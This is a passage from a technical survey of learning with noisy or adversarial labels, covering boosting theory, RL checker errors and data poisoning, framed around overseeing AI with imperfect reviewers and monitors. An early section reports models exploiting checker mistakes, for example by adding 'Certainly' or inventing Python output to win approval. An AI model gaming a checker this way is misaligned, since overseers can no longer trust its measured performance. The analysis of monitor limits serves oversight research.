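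J = 1 − (share of wrong answers approved) − (share of right answers rejected).

If both shares equal η, then J is 1 − 2η. When J is positive and the model initially produces a right answer at least sometimes, training eliminates the wrong answers, and the noise mainly affects how long this takes. When J is negative, the wrong answers take over. In experiments with a small model that wrote Python code, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the analysis predicted.

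Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on arithmetic problems and controlled which mistakes the checker made. Random errors only delayed learning. But when the checker approved every answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off lower than it did with a correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write Python-like code and invent its output.

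The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much its errors harmed training. One checker approved wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low, and accuracy levelled off. A narrower version that approved near misses on one side only made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the final results were worse.

Some patterned errors did little lasting harm. When a checker rejected every answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving. The models in these experiments could change their answers to avoid the checker's mistakes or take advantage of them. A student that learns from a fixed set of labels cannot do this, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about such students.

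Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured the effect of real human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from a widely used dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected errors in 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original answers gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. The loss is moderate given that 62% of the examples had errors, but the errors did not cancel out.

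They also trained a model on mathematics problems, half of which had a fixed wrong answer in the answer key. One method they tried, designed to correct for independent random errors, did no better than ordinary training, and both scored more than 3% lower on a standard test than training on correct answers. When the key to a problem is wrong, the checker always rejects the right answer and approves any wrong answer that matches the key, so J is negative for that problem, however accurate the key is on average.

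## Boosting when labels are wrong at random: a barrier at the noise rate

A student can learn from labels with random errors by choosing the candidate rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, provided the candidates include the true rule. A booster needs no such list, only a weak learner, which it can use without knowing what class of rules the learner was designed for. Schapire asked in the original paper on boosting whether boosting could also work when some labels are wrong.

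Kalai and Servedio (2005), in *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*, answered this for random classification noise. They assumed that the weak learner itself tolerates noise: it returns a rule with a true edge of γ even from labels flipped at any rate below one half. They then proved two results:

- A suitable booster can bring the true error of the final rule as close to the noise rate η as desired.
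- No efficient black-box booster can guarantee an error below η, if one-way functions exist.

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. A black-box booster runs the weak learner and uses the rules it returns, but cannot inspect how the learner works. All the boosters known to Kalai and Servedio were of this kind. If a reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, boosting therefore guarantees only a student that is wrong about as often.

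### A rule that never flags anything

A weak learner has to beat chance on every distribution, but on an unbalanced distribution this is trivial. Suppose 5% of code changes are unsafe. The rule "always safe" is right on 95% of changes, so it counts as a weak rule even though it can't tell safe changes from unsafe ones. With correct labels, a booster solves this problem by training the learner on equal numbers of safe and unsafe changes. "Always safe" is then right only half the time, so the learner has to return a better rule.

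Now suppose that the labels come from a reviewer who errs at random on 10% of changes. Out of 10,000 changes, the expected numbers are:

| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really unsafe | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Really safe | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |

The reviewer flags 1,400 changes, and only 450 of them, or 32%, are really unsafe. Even if the booster discards every change labelled safe, "always safe" is still right on 68% of the flagged changes that remain. Any mix that includes changes labelled safe has a smaller share of unsafe changes. A weak learner with an edge of up to 0.18 can therefore return "always safe" every time.

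In general, if a share p of cases is unsafe, the flagged cases consist of p(1 − η) unsafe ones and (1 − p)η safe ones. The unsafe ones are in the majority only if p is greater than η. For two noise rates, the share of flagged cases that are really unsafe is:

| Unsafe cases among all cases | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor wrong 10% of the time | 69% | 50% | 32% | 8% | 0.9% |
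| Supervisor wrong 1% of the time | 96% | 92% | 84% | 50% | 9% |

If the booster knows η, it can still calculate that 5% of the changes are unsafe from the 14% that are flagged, using the same correction as for a statistical query. But it cannot tell from the labels which changes are unsafe.

### A weak learner that withholds the answer

A booster can do more than sort examples by label. It could look for attributes that unsafe changes share. It could also build a training set from two changes, each repeated many times, which would be balanced if exactly one of them were unsafe. Kalai and Servedio constructed a target rule and a weak learner that defeat both strategies.

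The target rule is pseudorandom. No efficient algorithm can distinguish its answers from the tosses of a biased coin that comes up "unsafe" with a probability p just below η, so the attributes of a change give no usable clue. The weak learner has the complete target rule built in, and it works as follows:

1. It draws a large sample and makes a table of the instances that appear many times, with the majority label for each.
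2. It forms a simple rule that answers from the table where possible and otherwise answers "safe".
3. It draws a second sample. If unsafe instances that are missing from the table make up nearly half of this sample, it returns the target rule. Otherwise it returns the simple rule.

This learner has an edge on every distribution, because the simple rule beats chance except where step 3 replaces it. But a booster with noisy labels cannot efficiently assemble a sample that triggers the replacement, so it only receives the simple rule, which it could have built itself. It must therefore learn a pseudorandom rule without the learner's help, and no efficient algorithm can do that noticeably better than "always safe", which has an error of p. Since Kalai and Servedio can set p as close to η as they like, no black-box booster can guarantee an error below η.

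The proof needs a cryptographic assumption because a booster with unlimited time could succeed. It could draw a moderately sized sample and, for every possible set of wrong labels, correct those labels and run an ordinary booster on the result.

Burns and colleagues hoped that a weak supervisor's labels would elicit knowledge that a strong model already has. Kalai and Servedio constructed a weak learner containing a perfect rule that a booster with noisy labels cannot elicit. They made this learner as unhelpful as the definition allows, and ordinary training probably does not produce models like it. But a guarantee that assumes only an edge over chance has to cover this learner too.

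### How a booster reaches the noise rate

The booster in Kalai and Servedio's positive result builds a branching program, a kind of flowchart similar to a decision tree. At each step, a weak rule sends a code change left or right, and the endpoint it reaches, called a leaf, determines the answer. If the permitted error is η + τ, the procedure is:

1. Start with all changes in one leaf.
2. In each leaf, build a balanced training set and run the weak learner on it. Use the resulting rules to split the leaf where a split does most to separate safe changes from unsafe ones.
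3. Merge leaves that have similar shares of unsafe changes, so that the program does not grow too large.
4. Stop splitting a leaf when the smaller of its two groups, safe or unsafe, makes up less than η + τ/2 of it. Give the leaf the answer that is right for the larger group.

The finished leaves have error below η + τ/2. The booster continues until the remaining leaves add at most τ/2 to the total.

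To balance a leaf with noisy labels, the booster has to even out the error rates as well as the numbers of safe and unsafe changes. Suppose a leaf contains 10,000 changes, 30% of them unsafe, and η is 10%. The booster discards two thirds of the changes labelled safe, which leaves 2,800 safe changes and 2,800 unsafe ones. But 25% of the safe changes now have the wrong label, compared with 3.6% of the unsafe ones. The booster then flips about 18% of the "unsafe" labels at random, after which 20.6% of the labels in each group are wrong. The weak learner tolerates this. If only 12% of the changes in the leaf are unsafe, the same procedure leaves 45% of the labels wrong, and as the unsafe share falls towards 10%, the error rate approaches 50%, which is no better than random labelling.

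This design tolerates noise because an example's label has little influence on how the booster treats it. The weak rules determine which leaf a change reaches, and the label affects only the balancing within that leaf. In AdaBoost, by contrast, a wrong label can raise an example's weight round after round. *Martingale Boosting* (Long and Servedio, 2008) applies the same principle in a simpler booster, which groups changes by how many weak rules have flagged them so far. This booster can also reach any error above η.

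### Harm that is rarer than the supervisor's mistakes

Harmful behaviour by an AI system may well be rarer than its supervisor's mistakes. If so, a rule that labels everything safe already meets a guarantee of an error near η, so the guarantee does not ensure that any harm is detected. In the example, that rule is wrong on 5% of changes, half the reviewer's error rate, but it misses every unsafe change. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, even a supervisor who is wrong only 1% of the time flags about ten safe actions for every harmful one.

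Repeated labelling helps when errors are truly random. If the reviewer judges each change three times and errs independently each time, the majority verdict is wrong on 2.8% of changes. This is below the 5% share of unsafe changes, and 65% of flagged changes are unsafe. The booster in Kalai and Servedio's proof cannot use this method because its source of examples almost never returns the same instance twice. The company could use it, provided the reviewer does not tend to repeat the same mistake when judging a change again.

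### The okay learner

Kalai and Servedio found a way past the barrier by asking more of the learner. What they call an okay learner has to return a rule with a balanced error of at most 1/2 − γ, where

balanced error = ½ × (share of unsafe cases missed) + ½ × (share of safe cases flagged).

The rule "always safe" misses every unsafe change and flags no safe ones, so its balanced error is exactly one half and it does not qualify. A rule qualifies if and only if its answers correlate positively with the truth. The answers of an ordinary weak rule can correlate negatively with the truth. Suppose a change is unsafe if and only if it shows all three warning signs, and all combinations of signs are equally common. A rule that flags only changes with none of the signs is right 75% of the time, although every change it flags is safe and it misses every unsafe one.

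With a noise-tolerant okay learner, the branching-program booster can reach any desired accuracy at any noise rate below one half. It no longer has to build balanced training sets, the step that failed when unsafe cases were rarer than label errors.

Random errors multiply the covariance between a rule's answers and the labels by 1 − 2η, which weakens the correlation but does not reverse it. Suppose a rule flags 30% of unsafe changes and 10% of safe ones. It then flags 16.4% of the changes that the 10% reviewer labels unsafe and 10.1% of those labeled safe, a difference that a few thousand labels are enough to detect. The rule's balanced error is 40%, so it has an edge of 0.1 in the new sense. But its ordinary accuracy is 87%, below the 95% achieved by always answering "safe", so a company that chose its monitors by accuracy would reject it.

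To rely on this theorem, an overseer would therefore have to compare how often a monitor flags harmful cases with how often it flags harmless ones. Overall rates are not enough, because the booster keeps dividing the cases into smaller groups, and the learner has to find a rule that flags harmful cases more often than harmless ones within each group that still contains both. If some harmful cases look the same as harmless ones to every rule the learner can produce, they will end up in a group where no such rule exists, and boosting will make no more progress. The theorem also allows the learner more time as harmful cases become rarer, so the learner may need many more labels to find them. The theorem still assumes that the supervisor's errors are random.

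### Four examples that defeat AdaBoost

AdaBoost can do far worse than the noise rate. It chooses voting weights that make the average of exp(−y × f(x)) small, where y is the label and f(x) is the weighted vote. Many other boosters minimize a different function of y × f(x), called a potential. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied boosters whose potential is convex and falls towards zero as the vote for the labelled answer grows stronger. With a convex potential, the penalty for a wrong vote keeps rising as the vote gets worse, and the rise never slows. For every such potential and every noise rate between zero and one half, they constructed a set of four examples, two of which the booster gets wrong.

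The construction uses two weak rules that return numbers between −1 and 1, to express confidence as well as an answer. The correct label for all four examples is +1. One version of it looks like this:

| Example | First rule | Second rule | AdaBoost's vote with 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Puller | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Penalizer (two copies) | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

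The first rule alone classifies all four examples correctly. But if 10% of the labels are wrong, AdaBoost's potential is lowest when the first rule has a weight of about 1.27 and the second about 2.01. The resulting vote misclassifies both penalizers.

A much larger weight on the first rule would move all four votes further onto the correct side, but it would also make the vote on the large-margin example very confident, and the penalty for that example's wrongly labelled copies would become very large. The first rule's weight therefore stays low, and it contributes almost nothing to the other three votes. The booster can still reduce the penalty on the puller by giving weight to the second rule. That weight moves the puller's vote toward the correct side five times as far as it moves each penalizer's vote toward the wrong side, so the total penalty falls even though both penalizers end up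 on the wrong side.

More data would not help, because the theorem concerns the exact long-run share of wrong labels, not an unlucky sample. Stopping early does not help either. Long and Servedio showed that rotating the examples by a suitable angle makes the booster reach the bad vote in its first round. A fixed limit on the total voting weight fails on a similar data set.

The theorem covers idealized versions of the boosters, and the weak rules in its proof return degrees of confidence. Long and Servedio therefore also ran experiments with rules that answer only yes or no. They used 4,000 examples with 21 attributes and flipped 10% of the labels. An equal vote of the 21 attributes gives the correct answer on every example. After 100 rounds, AdaBoost's average training error was 33%. LogitBoost and MadaBoost, which have gentler potentials, averaged 30% and 27%.

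Changing the potential solves only part of the problem. One proposal replaces the curved potential with a straight line, so that random errors no longer affect which vote is best. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, constructed a simple data set on which that best vote is wrong half the time even when every label is correct. With a straight line, strengthening the vote on an example that is already right improves the potential as much as correcting a mistake, so the booster does not concentrate on its errors.

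Freund designed boosters with non-convex potentials, which limit the penalty for a badly wrong vote. In *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009), one of them performed much better than AdaBoost and LogitBoost on the kind of problem Long and Servedio had described. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reported further experiments that supported this approach. Its likely drawback for oversight is that a booster that stops fitting examples whose labels contradict its vote may also stop fitting rare harmful cases that are correctly labelled.

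### Is the weighted vote to blame?

In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters Irrespective of Model Choice*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) argued that researchers had drawn the wrong lesson from the four examples. Hundreds of papers had blamed the convex potential or the boosting procedure. Mansour and colleagues kept both and changed the kind of rule the booster builds. Their general booster can produce weighted votes, decision trees, nearest-neighbour rules and several other types. On Long and Servedio's data, it fails when it builds a weighted vote but succeeds with the other types.

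A decision tree with a single leaf solves the problem in one step. At a noise rate of 10%, 90% of the labels are +1, so the tree answers +1 with moderate confidence and is right on all four examples. A weighted vote of the two rules cannot do this, because any weight that gives it moderate confidence on the penalizers makes it extremely confident on the large-margin example. In experiments with four loss functions, Mansour and colleagues found that trees and nearest-neighbour rules always reached the best possible prediction, while weighted votes fell to 50% accuracy when the small values in the data were small enough.

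The two sides agree on most of the facts. Long and Servedio had already written that their proof relies on the limits of linear votes, and that branching-program boosters can learn the same data. Those boosters can bring the error as close as desired to the noise rate η. If η is below one quarter, they can therefore bring the error below one quarter, which means no errors on four equally weighted examples.

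The reply matters for AI systems because a large neural network can express far more than a weighted vote of two fixed rules, so the four examples are weak evidence that random label errors would ruin such a student. But Mansour and colleagues assumed that the learner sees every possible instance in training, so we can't infer from their result how well a flexible student would do on new cases after fitting noisy labels. Kalai and Servedio's barrier also still holds, because it applies even when the booster can output any efficiently computable rule.

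### Limiting the weight of each example

Smooth boosting limits how much weight any one example can receive. *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) described a weak learner that keeps its edge as long as no more than 10% of its examples are corrupt. Suppose 1% of the whole sample is corrupt. If a booster gives some examples 20 times the average weight, corrupt examples could make up 20% of the weight in what the learner receives, and its guarantee would no longer hold. Capping each example at 10 times the average weight keeps the corrupt share to at most 10%.

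The cap also limits the accuracy the booster can guarantee. In Servedio's algorithm, SmoothBoost, the cap is 1/κ times the average weight, where κ is the share of the sample that the final vote may get wrong. A cap of 10 allows errors on up to 10% of the sample. To guarantee an error rate below 1%, the cap would have to be 100, and the corrupt 1% could then carry all the weight. If harmful cases make up less than κ of the sample, the vote can miss all of them and still meet the guarantee.

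In smooth boosting, the weak learner needs an edge only on distributions that respect the cap. With a cap of 10, a type of case that makes up 1% of the sample can never carry more than 10% of the weight, so the learner may be able to fail on it completely and still have an edge overall. But smooth boosting needs more rounds and more data. For κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, SmoothBoost's bound is about 2,100 rounds, while AdaBoost's is 116. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) proved in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting* that high accuracy can require roughly 1/γ² times as many examples as the weak learner uses. About 1/γ times as many is enough if the learner has an edge on every distribution and computing time is no concern.

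Capping the weight of each example does not by itself solve the problem of random label errors. MadaBoost uses such a cap, yet Long and Servedio's theorem applies to its potential. Smooth boosters can tolerate even malicious noise, but how much they can tolerate depends on the edge. The branching-program boosters tolerate random noise at any rate below one half, however small the edge.

### Why other algorithms can get past the noise rate

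Angluin and Laird proved that a student can reach any accuracy from randomly flipped labels, so the labels contain enough information to get past the barrier. The barrier arises because an efficient black-box booster has to work for every class of rules without knowing which class it has been given. In Kalai and Servedio's proof, each class contains only one rule, so an algorithm designed for that class could output the rule without looking at any labels.

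Algorithms that achieve error below the noise rate use the structure of a particular class. The method for conjunctions, for example, tests each condition separately. Kalai and Servedio also cite an algorithm by Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala for linear threshold rules, which add up weighted attributes and compare the total with a cutoff. The algorithm removes outlying instances and then uses a form of boosting designed for this one problem.

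Javed Aslam and Scott Decatur gave a more general solution for weak learners that use only statistical queries, which can be answered from noisy labels. They showed how to boost any such learner to arbitrary accuracy. Their result does not cover learners that also examine individual unlabelled instances. The learner that withholds its answer must do this to check which instances it has received.

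The barrier applies to a company that can only call a weak learner through an interface, knows only that the learner has an edge, and has only noisy labels to train it with. A company that trains a student directly on its reviewer's labels is not running a black-box booster, so the barrier does not prevent the student from surpassing a reviewer whose errors are random. Black-box boosters face a similar limit under Massart noise, where the error rate varies from one question to another.

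## Errors that depend on the question or are chosen by an adversary

Reviewers probably make more mistakes on intricate code changes than on trivial ones, whereas a reviewer who erred at random would be wrong equally often on both. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) cites research on human annotators whose error rates differed from item to item. Mistakes can also have little to do with difficulty, such as those caused by a judge's consistent bias or by someone tampering with the training data.

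Massart noise allows the error rate to vary from question to question, up to a limit. Agnostic learning allows any labels at all. Malicious and nasty noise let an adversary replace whole examples. The guarantees mostly weaken in that order, but some theorems make up for worse labels by assuming a more capable weak learner.

### Massart noise: a limit on the error rate for every question

For Massart noise, the limit is a number η below one half, and the student does not know which changes are hard.

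The correct label is still more likely than the wrong one on every change, so the true rule still fits the labels best. Diochnos presents a proof by Robert Sloan that covers an even looser model, malicious classification noise, where an adversary may flip any of the labels in a random share η. If the adversary flips them all, this is random classification noise, and with enough labels the true rule agrees with more of them than any bad rule does. Each label the adversary leaves correct instead adds one agreement for the true rule and at most one for a bad rule, so the true rule's lead cannot shrink.

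The formula for random noise therefore still gives a sufficient number of labels. With a bound of 30%, about 136,000 labels are enough to pick from the 3.5 billion candidates a conjunction with an error below 5%. But the student has to find the rule that fits the labels best, and there may be no efficient way to do that.

Diakonikolas and colleagues studied what an efficient booster can achieve with a weak learner that tolerates Massart noise. They assumed that on any distribution where the error rate is below 1/2 − α for every instance, the learner returns a rule that agrees with at least a fraction 1/2 + γ of the labels. When α is small, their booster uses this learner to build a vote that disagrees with little more than a fraction η of the labels.

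Here η is the worst error rate on any question, which can be far above the average. Suppose one change in 15 involves code that runs in parallel, and the reviewer is wrong on 30% of these changes and on no others. The reviewer's overall error rate is then 2%, but the theorem guarantees only that the student disagrees with at most about 30% of the labels.

The bound on true error is weaker still. Where the student is wrong, the label is right at least 70% of the time and so contradicts the student. A student with a true error of e therefore disagrees with at least 0.7e of the labels. If it disagrees with 30% of them, its true error can be as high as 43%, so the theorem allows a student that errs about 20 times as often as its supervisor.

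The company can check whether its student is that bad by comparing the student's labels with fresh labels from the same reviewer. If the two disagree on 3% of new changes, the same inequality limits the student's true error to 3% / 0.7, or 4.3%. This check is valid only if the reviewer's error rate is at most 30% on every type of change. The reviewer with the blind spot breaks that condition, and a student that copied this reviewer would pass the check with no disagreements.

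### How the Massart booster keeps its training data usable

A booster normally gives less weight to examples that its current vote gets right. Under Massart noise, this can make wrong labels outweigh right ones. For example, suppose a hard change appears 100 times, 70 with the right label and 30 with the wrong one. If the vote already gives the right answer, the booster reduces the weight of the 70. Once each of the 70 weighs less than 3/7 as much as each of the 30, the wrong labels have most of the weight, and the weak learner's guarantee no longer applies. Smooth boosting caps the weight of each example, but this does not prevent the problem, which depends on the ratio between the weights in the two groups.

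The booster of Diakonikolas and colleagues avoids the problem by leaving some examples out. Each round works as follows:

1. Withhold every example on which the current vote is already confident, whatever its label.
2. Among the rest, give full weight to examples whose labels contradict the vote and less weight to those whose labels match it.
3. Run the weak learner on these examples and add its rule to the vote.
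4. Compare the vote with the labels of the withheld examples. If it disagrees with more than η + ε of them, lower its confidence, which returns them to training.

Step 1 has to ignore the labels. If it withheld only the 70 copies that match the vote, the learner would receive only the 30 wrong ones. The threshold for "confident" falls as the worst error rate η rises, so the booster has to withhold examples sooner. The procedure stops when little weight is left in training. The number of rounds this takes grows with 1/γ², as it does for AdaBoost.

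### A few hard cases are enough to block the booster

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no efficient black-box booster can get its error noticeably below η, if one-way functions exist. Kalai and Servedio had shown this for random noise, where the average and worst noise rates are the same. The new result holds even when the average rate is far below the worst.

To see why, suppose that 30% of changes are unsafe. The reviewer labels everything correctly except for a rare type of safe change, which the reviewer wrongly flags 30% of the time. If the booster passes on the changes as they are, the weak learner can answer "always safe" and be right on about 70% of them. To get anything more useful, the booster has to balance the two labels, for example by keeping only three out of every seven changes labelled safe. This is what happens to 1,000 changes of the rare type:

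| | Labelled safe (correct) | Labelled unsafe (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Before balancing | 700 | 300 |
| After discarding four sevenths of the "safe" labels | 300 | 300 |
| After flipping two sevenths of the "safe" labels instead | 500 | 500 |

Either way, the labels on the rare type become as random as coin tosses. The weak learner has no guarantee on such data, so it may again answer "always safe". The booster could avoid this by leaving out the rare type, but in the proof it cannot distinguish these changes from the others.

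The wrong labels can also be rare. With η = 30% and α = 0.1, the proof's construction mislabels fewer than 3 examples in 100,000, so a supervisor can be right 99.997% of the time without improving what a black-box booster can guarantee.

The weak learner in this proof, which Diakonikolas and colleagues call "rude", is even less helpful than Kalai and Servedio's. It contains no information about the true rule, whereas Kalai and Servedio's learner contained the rule but did not return it. The rude learner always returns the kind of simple rule that Kalai and Servedio's learner used, which gives the majority label on frequent instances and "safe" on everything else.

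This learner still meets the definition. If the error rate is below one half on every instance, the majority label of a frequent instance is almost certainly correct. On the remaining instances, "safe" beats chance unless the booster has balanced the labels, and balancing them violates the noise bound. But the booster could have computed every rule it receives without the learner, and since the true rule is pseudorandom here too, the final vote does no better than "always safe".

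The proof depends on a strict reading of the weak learner's guarantee, under which the guarantee no longer applies if even one example in 10,000 has labels that are too noisy. So few bad labels would hardly affect an ordinary learning algorithm. The result shows that the definition of a Massart weak learner is too weak to support a better boosting guarantee, but it is little evidence of how often boosting would fail in practice. A company that can recognize its reviewer's hard cases could set them aside, which would lower η for the rest, but it would then need another way to oversee the hard cases.

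Algorithms designed for one class of rules can get past the barrier under random noise, but this is much harder under Massart noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that the best efficient algorithm for linear threshold rules also stops at η. They cite proofs that statistical-query algorithms cannot efficiently come close to the lowest possible disagreement rate for these rules, or even for simple conjunctions. Testing each condition separately works for conjunctions under random noise, but it relies on the error rate being the same everywhere.

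### Agnostic learning: nearly as good as the best rule in a class

In agnostic learning, the student has to agree with the labels nearly as often as the best rule in some reference class. Researchers usually measure agreement by correlation, which is 1 minus twice the disagreement rate. A rule that matches every label has a correlation of 1, and random guessing has a correlation of 0.

Da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting*, define an agnostic weak learner as an algorithm that, for any distribution of labelled examples, returns with at least some fixed probability a rule with

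correlation ≥ γ₀ × (correlation of the best rule in the class) − ε₀.

Suppose γ₀ is 0.2 and ε₀ is 0.05. If the best rule agrees with 80% of the labels, its correlation is 0.6. The learner must reach a correlation of 0.07, which means agreeing with 53.5% of the labels. If the best rule agrees with 62.5% of them, the required correlation is zero, and random guessing is enough. When some rule in the class matches every label, the definition reduces to the usual one for correct labels.

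Their booster works with any such learner, provided γ₀ is greater than ε₀. Its disagreement rate comes within ε of the best rule's if it has, up to logarithmic factors, about

d / (γ₀²ε²)

labelled examples, where d is the VC dimension of the weak rules and ε₀ is not too close to γ₀. If the best rule matches nearly every label, ε² becomes ε. da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026), in *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, report a matching lower bound, so no agnostic booster can manage with substantially fewer.

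The 2025 method is far too slow to use because it runs an ordinary booster on every possible labelling of the training examples. For 10,000 examples there are 2^10,000 labellings, a number with more than 3,000 digits. One of these labellings matches the best rule exactly, and the booster succeeds on that one. The method then compares the votes from all the runs on further labelled examples to find a good one.

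The 2026 algorithm needs about as many labels, and its running time is polynomial in the number of examples, n, but the exponent is very large. If the weak learner needs m₀ examples, the bound on the number of calls to it grows as n^(m₀+3). With 10,000 training examples and a learner that needs 50, the bound is about 10^212 calls. Older algorithms are efficient, but they need at least 1/(γ₀ε) times as many examples, or 200 times as many when γ₀ is 0.1 and ε is 0.05. One of them, by Ghai and Singh, does not need labels for the extra examples.

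### What an agnostic guarantee is worth to an overseer

An agnostic guarantee can look better than the one for Massart noise. For the reviewer who is wrong on 2% of changes overall and 30% of the hard ones, the agnostic guarantee is a disagreement rate near 2% if the reference class contains the true rule, while the Massart guarantee is near 30%. Agnostic labels are harder to learn from, but the agnostic booster starts with a much more capable weak learner. An agnostic booster therefore does not automatically provide a Massart booster, as Diakonikolas and colleagues point out.

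There may be no efficient learner of this kind for the task. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that even weak agnostic learning is computationally intractable for linear threshold rules. It is also hard for a single rectangle, a rule that requires each of several numbers to lie within a given range. Under Massart noise, however, their booster can efficiently learn rules that combine several rectangles.

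The same difficulty arises for conjunctions. Servedio explains that an efficient agnostic learner for them would also solve the problem of learning DNF formulas, which accept an instance if it satisfies at least one of several conjunctions. Valiant posed that problem in 1984, and it was still open at the time of Servedio's survey. Because efficient agnostic boosters exist, even an efficient weak agnostic learner for conjunctions would be enough. The fastest agnostic algorithm that Servedio lists for conjunctions over n attributes takes time that grows at least as fast as n^√n, which is about 10^20 steps for 100 attributes, ignoring constants.

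Even with a suitable learner, the guarantee only concerns agreement with the labels, so a student that copies the reviewer with the blind spot fully satisfies it. If the reference class contains the true rule but no rule that agrees with this reviewer's labels more often, the guarantee also allows a student that disagrees with 20% of the labels and is wrong on up to 40% of changes.

A narrow reference class also does not prevent the student from copying the reviewer. The class only sets the standard the student has to meet. The student is a weighted vote, which can often express rules outside the class, including the reviewer's mistakes.

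### Malicious noise: an adversary who replaces examples

Under malicious noise, an adversary can replace a randomly chosen share η of the examples. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that, for any nontrivial class of rules, no learner can guarantee an error below ε if η is ε/(1 + ε) or more. Guaranteeing an error below 5% therefore requires a noise rate under 4.8%.

Diochnos gives a short version of the proof. Take two rules that agree on one instance, a routine change, and disagree on another, a disputed change. Routine changes make up 95% of the distribution and disputed ones 5%. The adversary replaces every example it can with the disputed change and labels it incorrectly. At a noise rate of 4.76%, the adversary controls about 500 of every 10,500 examples. The student then expects to see the following:

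| | If disputed changes are safe | If disputed changes are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Routine changes, correctly labelled | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Disputed changes labelled safe | 500 genuine | 500 planted |
| Disputed changes labelled unsafe | 500 planted | 500 genuine |

The two columns contain the same examples in the same proportions, so no amount of data can tell the student which rule is true. Whatever it answers on the disputed change, it is wrong in one of the two cases, with an error of 5%. In general, the adversary needs as many planted examples as there are genuine disputed ones:

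η = (1 − η)ε, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε).

The argument also holds at higher noise rates, because the adversary can make the rest of its examples truthful. Solving for ε shows that no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η) when the noise rate is η. At a noise rate of 20%, this limit is 25%.

The adversary succeeds by adding disputed changes to the sample. If it could only alter labels on randomly chosen examples, it could mislabel about one in 21 of the disputed changes, and the correct labels would easily outnumber the wrong ones. This is why a student can tolerate malicious classification noise at any rate below one half but only a little malicious noise.

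### Why the published limits differ

Servedio's survey gives a higher limit for the same theorem, 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is 9.1% instead of 4.8% for an error of 5%. The two-rule argument yields either limit, depending on whether the student may answer at random.

A student that tosses a coin for every disputed change is wrong on half of them, whichever rule is true. If disputed changes make up 5% of the distribution, its error is 2.5%, which is below the 5% target. The table above therefore only rules out students that always give the same answer to the same question. To rule out students that answer at random as well, the disputed changes have to make up 10% of the distribution. A student that gets fewer than half of them wrong under one rule then gets more than half wrong under the other, so its error is at least 5% in one of the two cases. The adversary needs enough planted examples to match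 twice as many genuine ones, so η = (1 − η) × 2ε, which gives Servedio's limit.

A student can reach the limits, up to constant factors. Servedio notes that Kearns and Li also proved that a student that finds a rule fitting nearly all the examples can tolerate malicious noise at a rate proportional to ε. Finding such a rule may take too long, so they also showed how to make any efficient learner tolerate some malicious noise. Their method runs the learner several times on different data and tests the results on new examples. If the learner needs s examples, the method tolerates a noise rate of roughly log(s)/s. For the 532 examples in the earlier calculation for conjunctions, this is about 1%, ignoring constants.

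### Nasty noise: an adversary who picks the examples

A nasty adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt. It corrupts the same number on average as an adversary under malicious noise, but it can choose the examples whose corruption does the most damage.

Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 changes are of a disputed type and share the same correct label. An adversary who can corrupt 20% of the sample can flip the labels on 2,000 of them. Half of the disputed changes are then labelled "safe" and half "unsafe", so the student can't tell from the labels which is correct. A student that always gives the same answer for the disputed type may be wrong on 40% of all changes. In general, the limit is an error rate of 2η, where η is the fraction of the sample the adversary can corrupt. The adversary in this example altered only labels, so the harm comes entirely from its freedom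 to choose which ones to flip.

Diochnos gives a similar example in which the adversary defeats a student that picks the best-fitting rule. The true answer depends only on how many attributes are present, so the student in effect labels each instance by majority vote among the training examples with the same number of attributes. To make the student wrong on 5% of instances, the adversary selects groups of examples, each with a given number of attributes, that together make up slightly more than 5% of instances, and flips just over half of the labels in each group. This requires flipping little more than 2.5% of the labels in the sample.

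The following table shows the lowest error that a student can guarantee at a noise rate of 20% if it has unlimited data and computing time and always gives the same answer to the same question.

| Kind of error | Who decides which labels are wrong | Lowest error a student can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance | As low as desired |
| Massart noise, at most 20% on each question | Chance, at a rate that depends on the question | As low as desired |
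| Malicious classification noise | Chance offers the labels, an adversary decides | As low as desired |
| Malicious noise | Chance offers the examples, an adversary rewrites them | 25% |
| Any labels, 20% of them wrong | No restriction | 40% |
| Nasty noise | An adversary picks the examples and rewrites them | 40% |

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, found that when computing time is limited, the answer depends on whether the learner has to work for every distribution. If it does, the two models are nearly equivalent. Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn to an error of ε under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same noise rate η, with an error of about ε(1 − η) + η. If ε is the best possible error under malicious noise, this formula gives exactly 2η.

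If the distribution is fixed, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. Blanc and colleagues showed that, if one-way functions exist, there are classes of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy despite malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate. The same holds for any smaller fraction, with a suitable choice of class.

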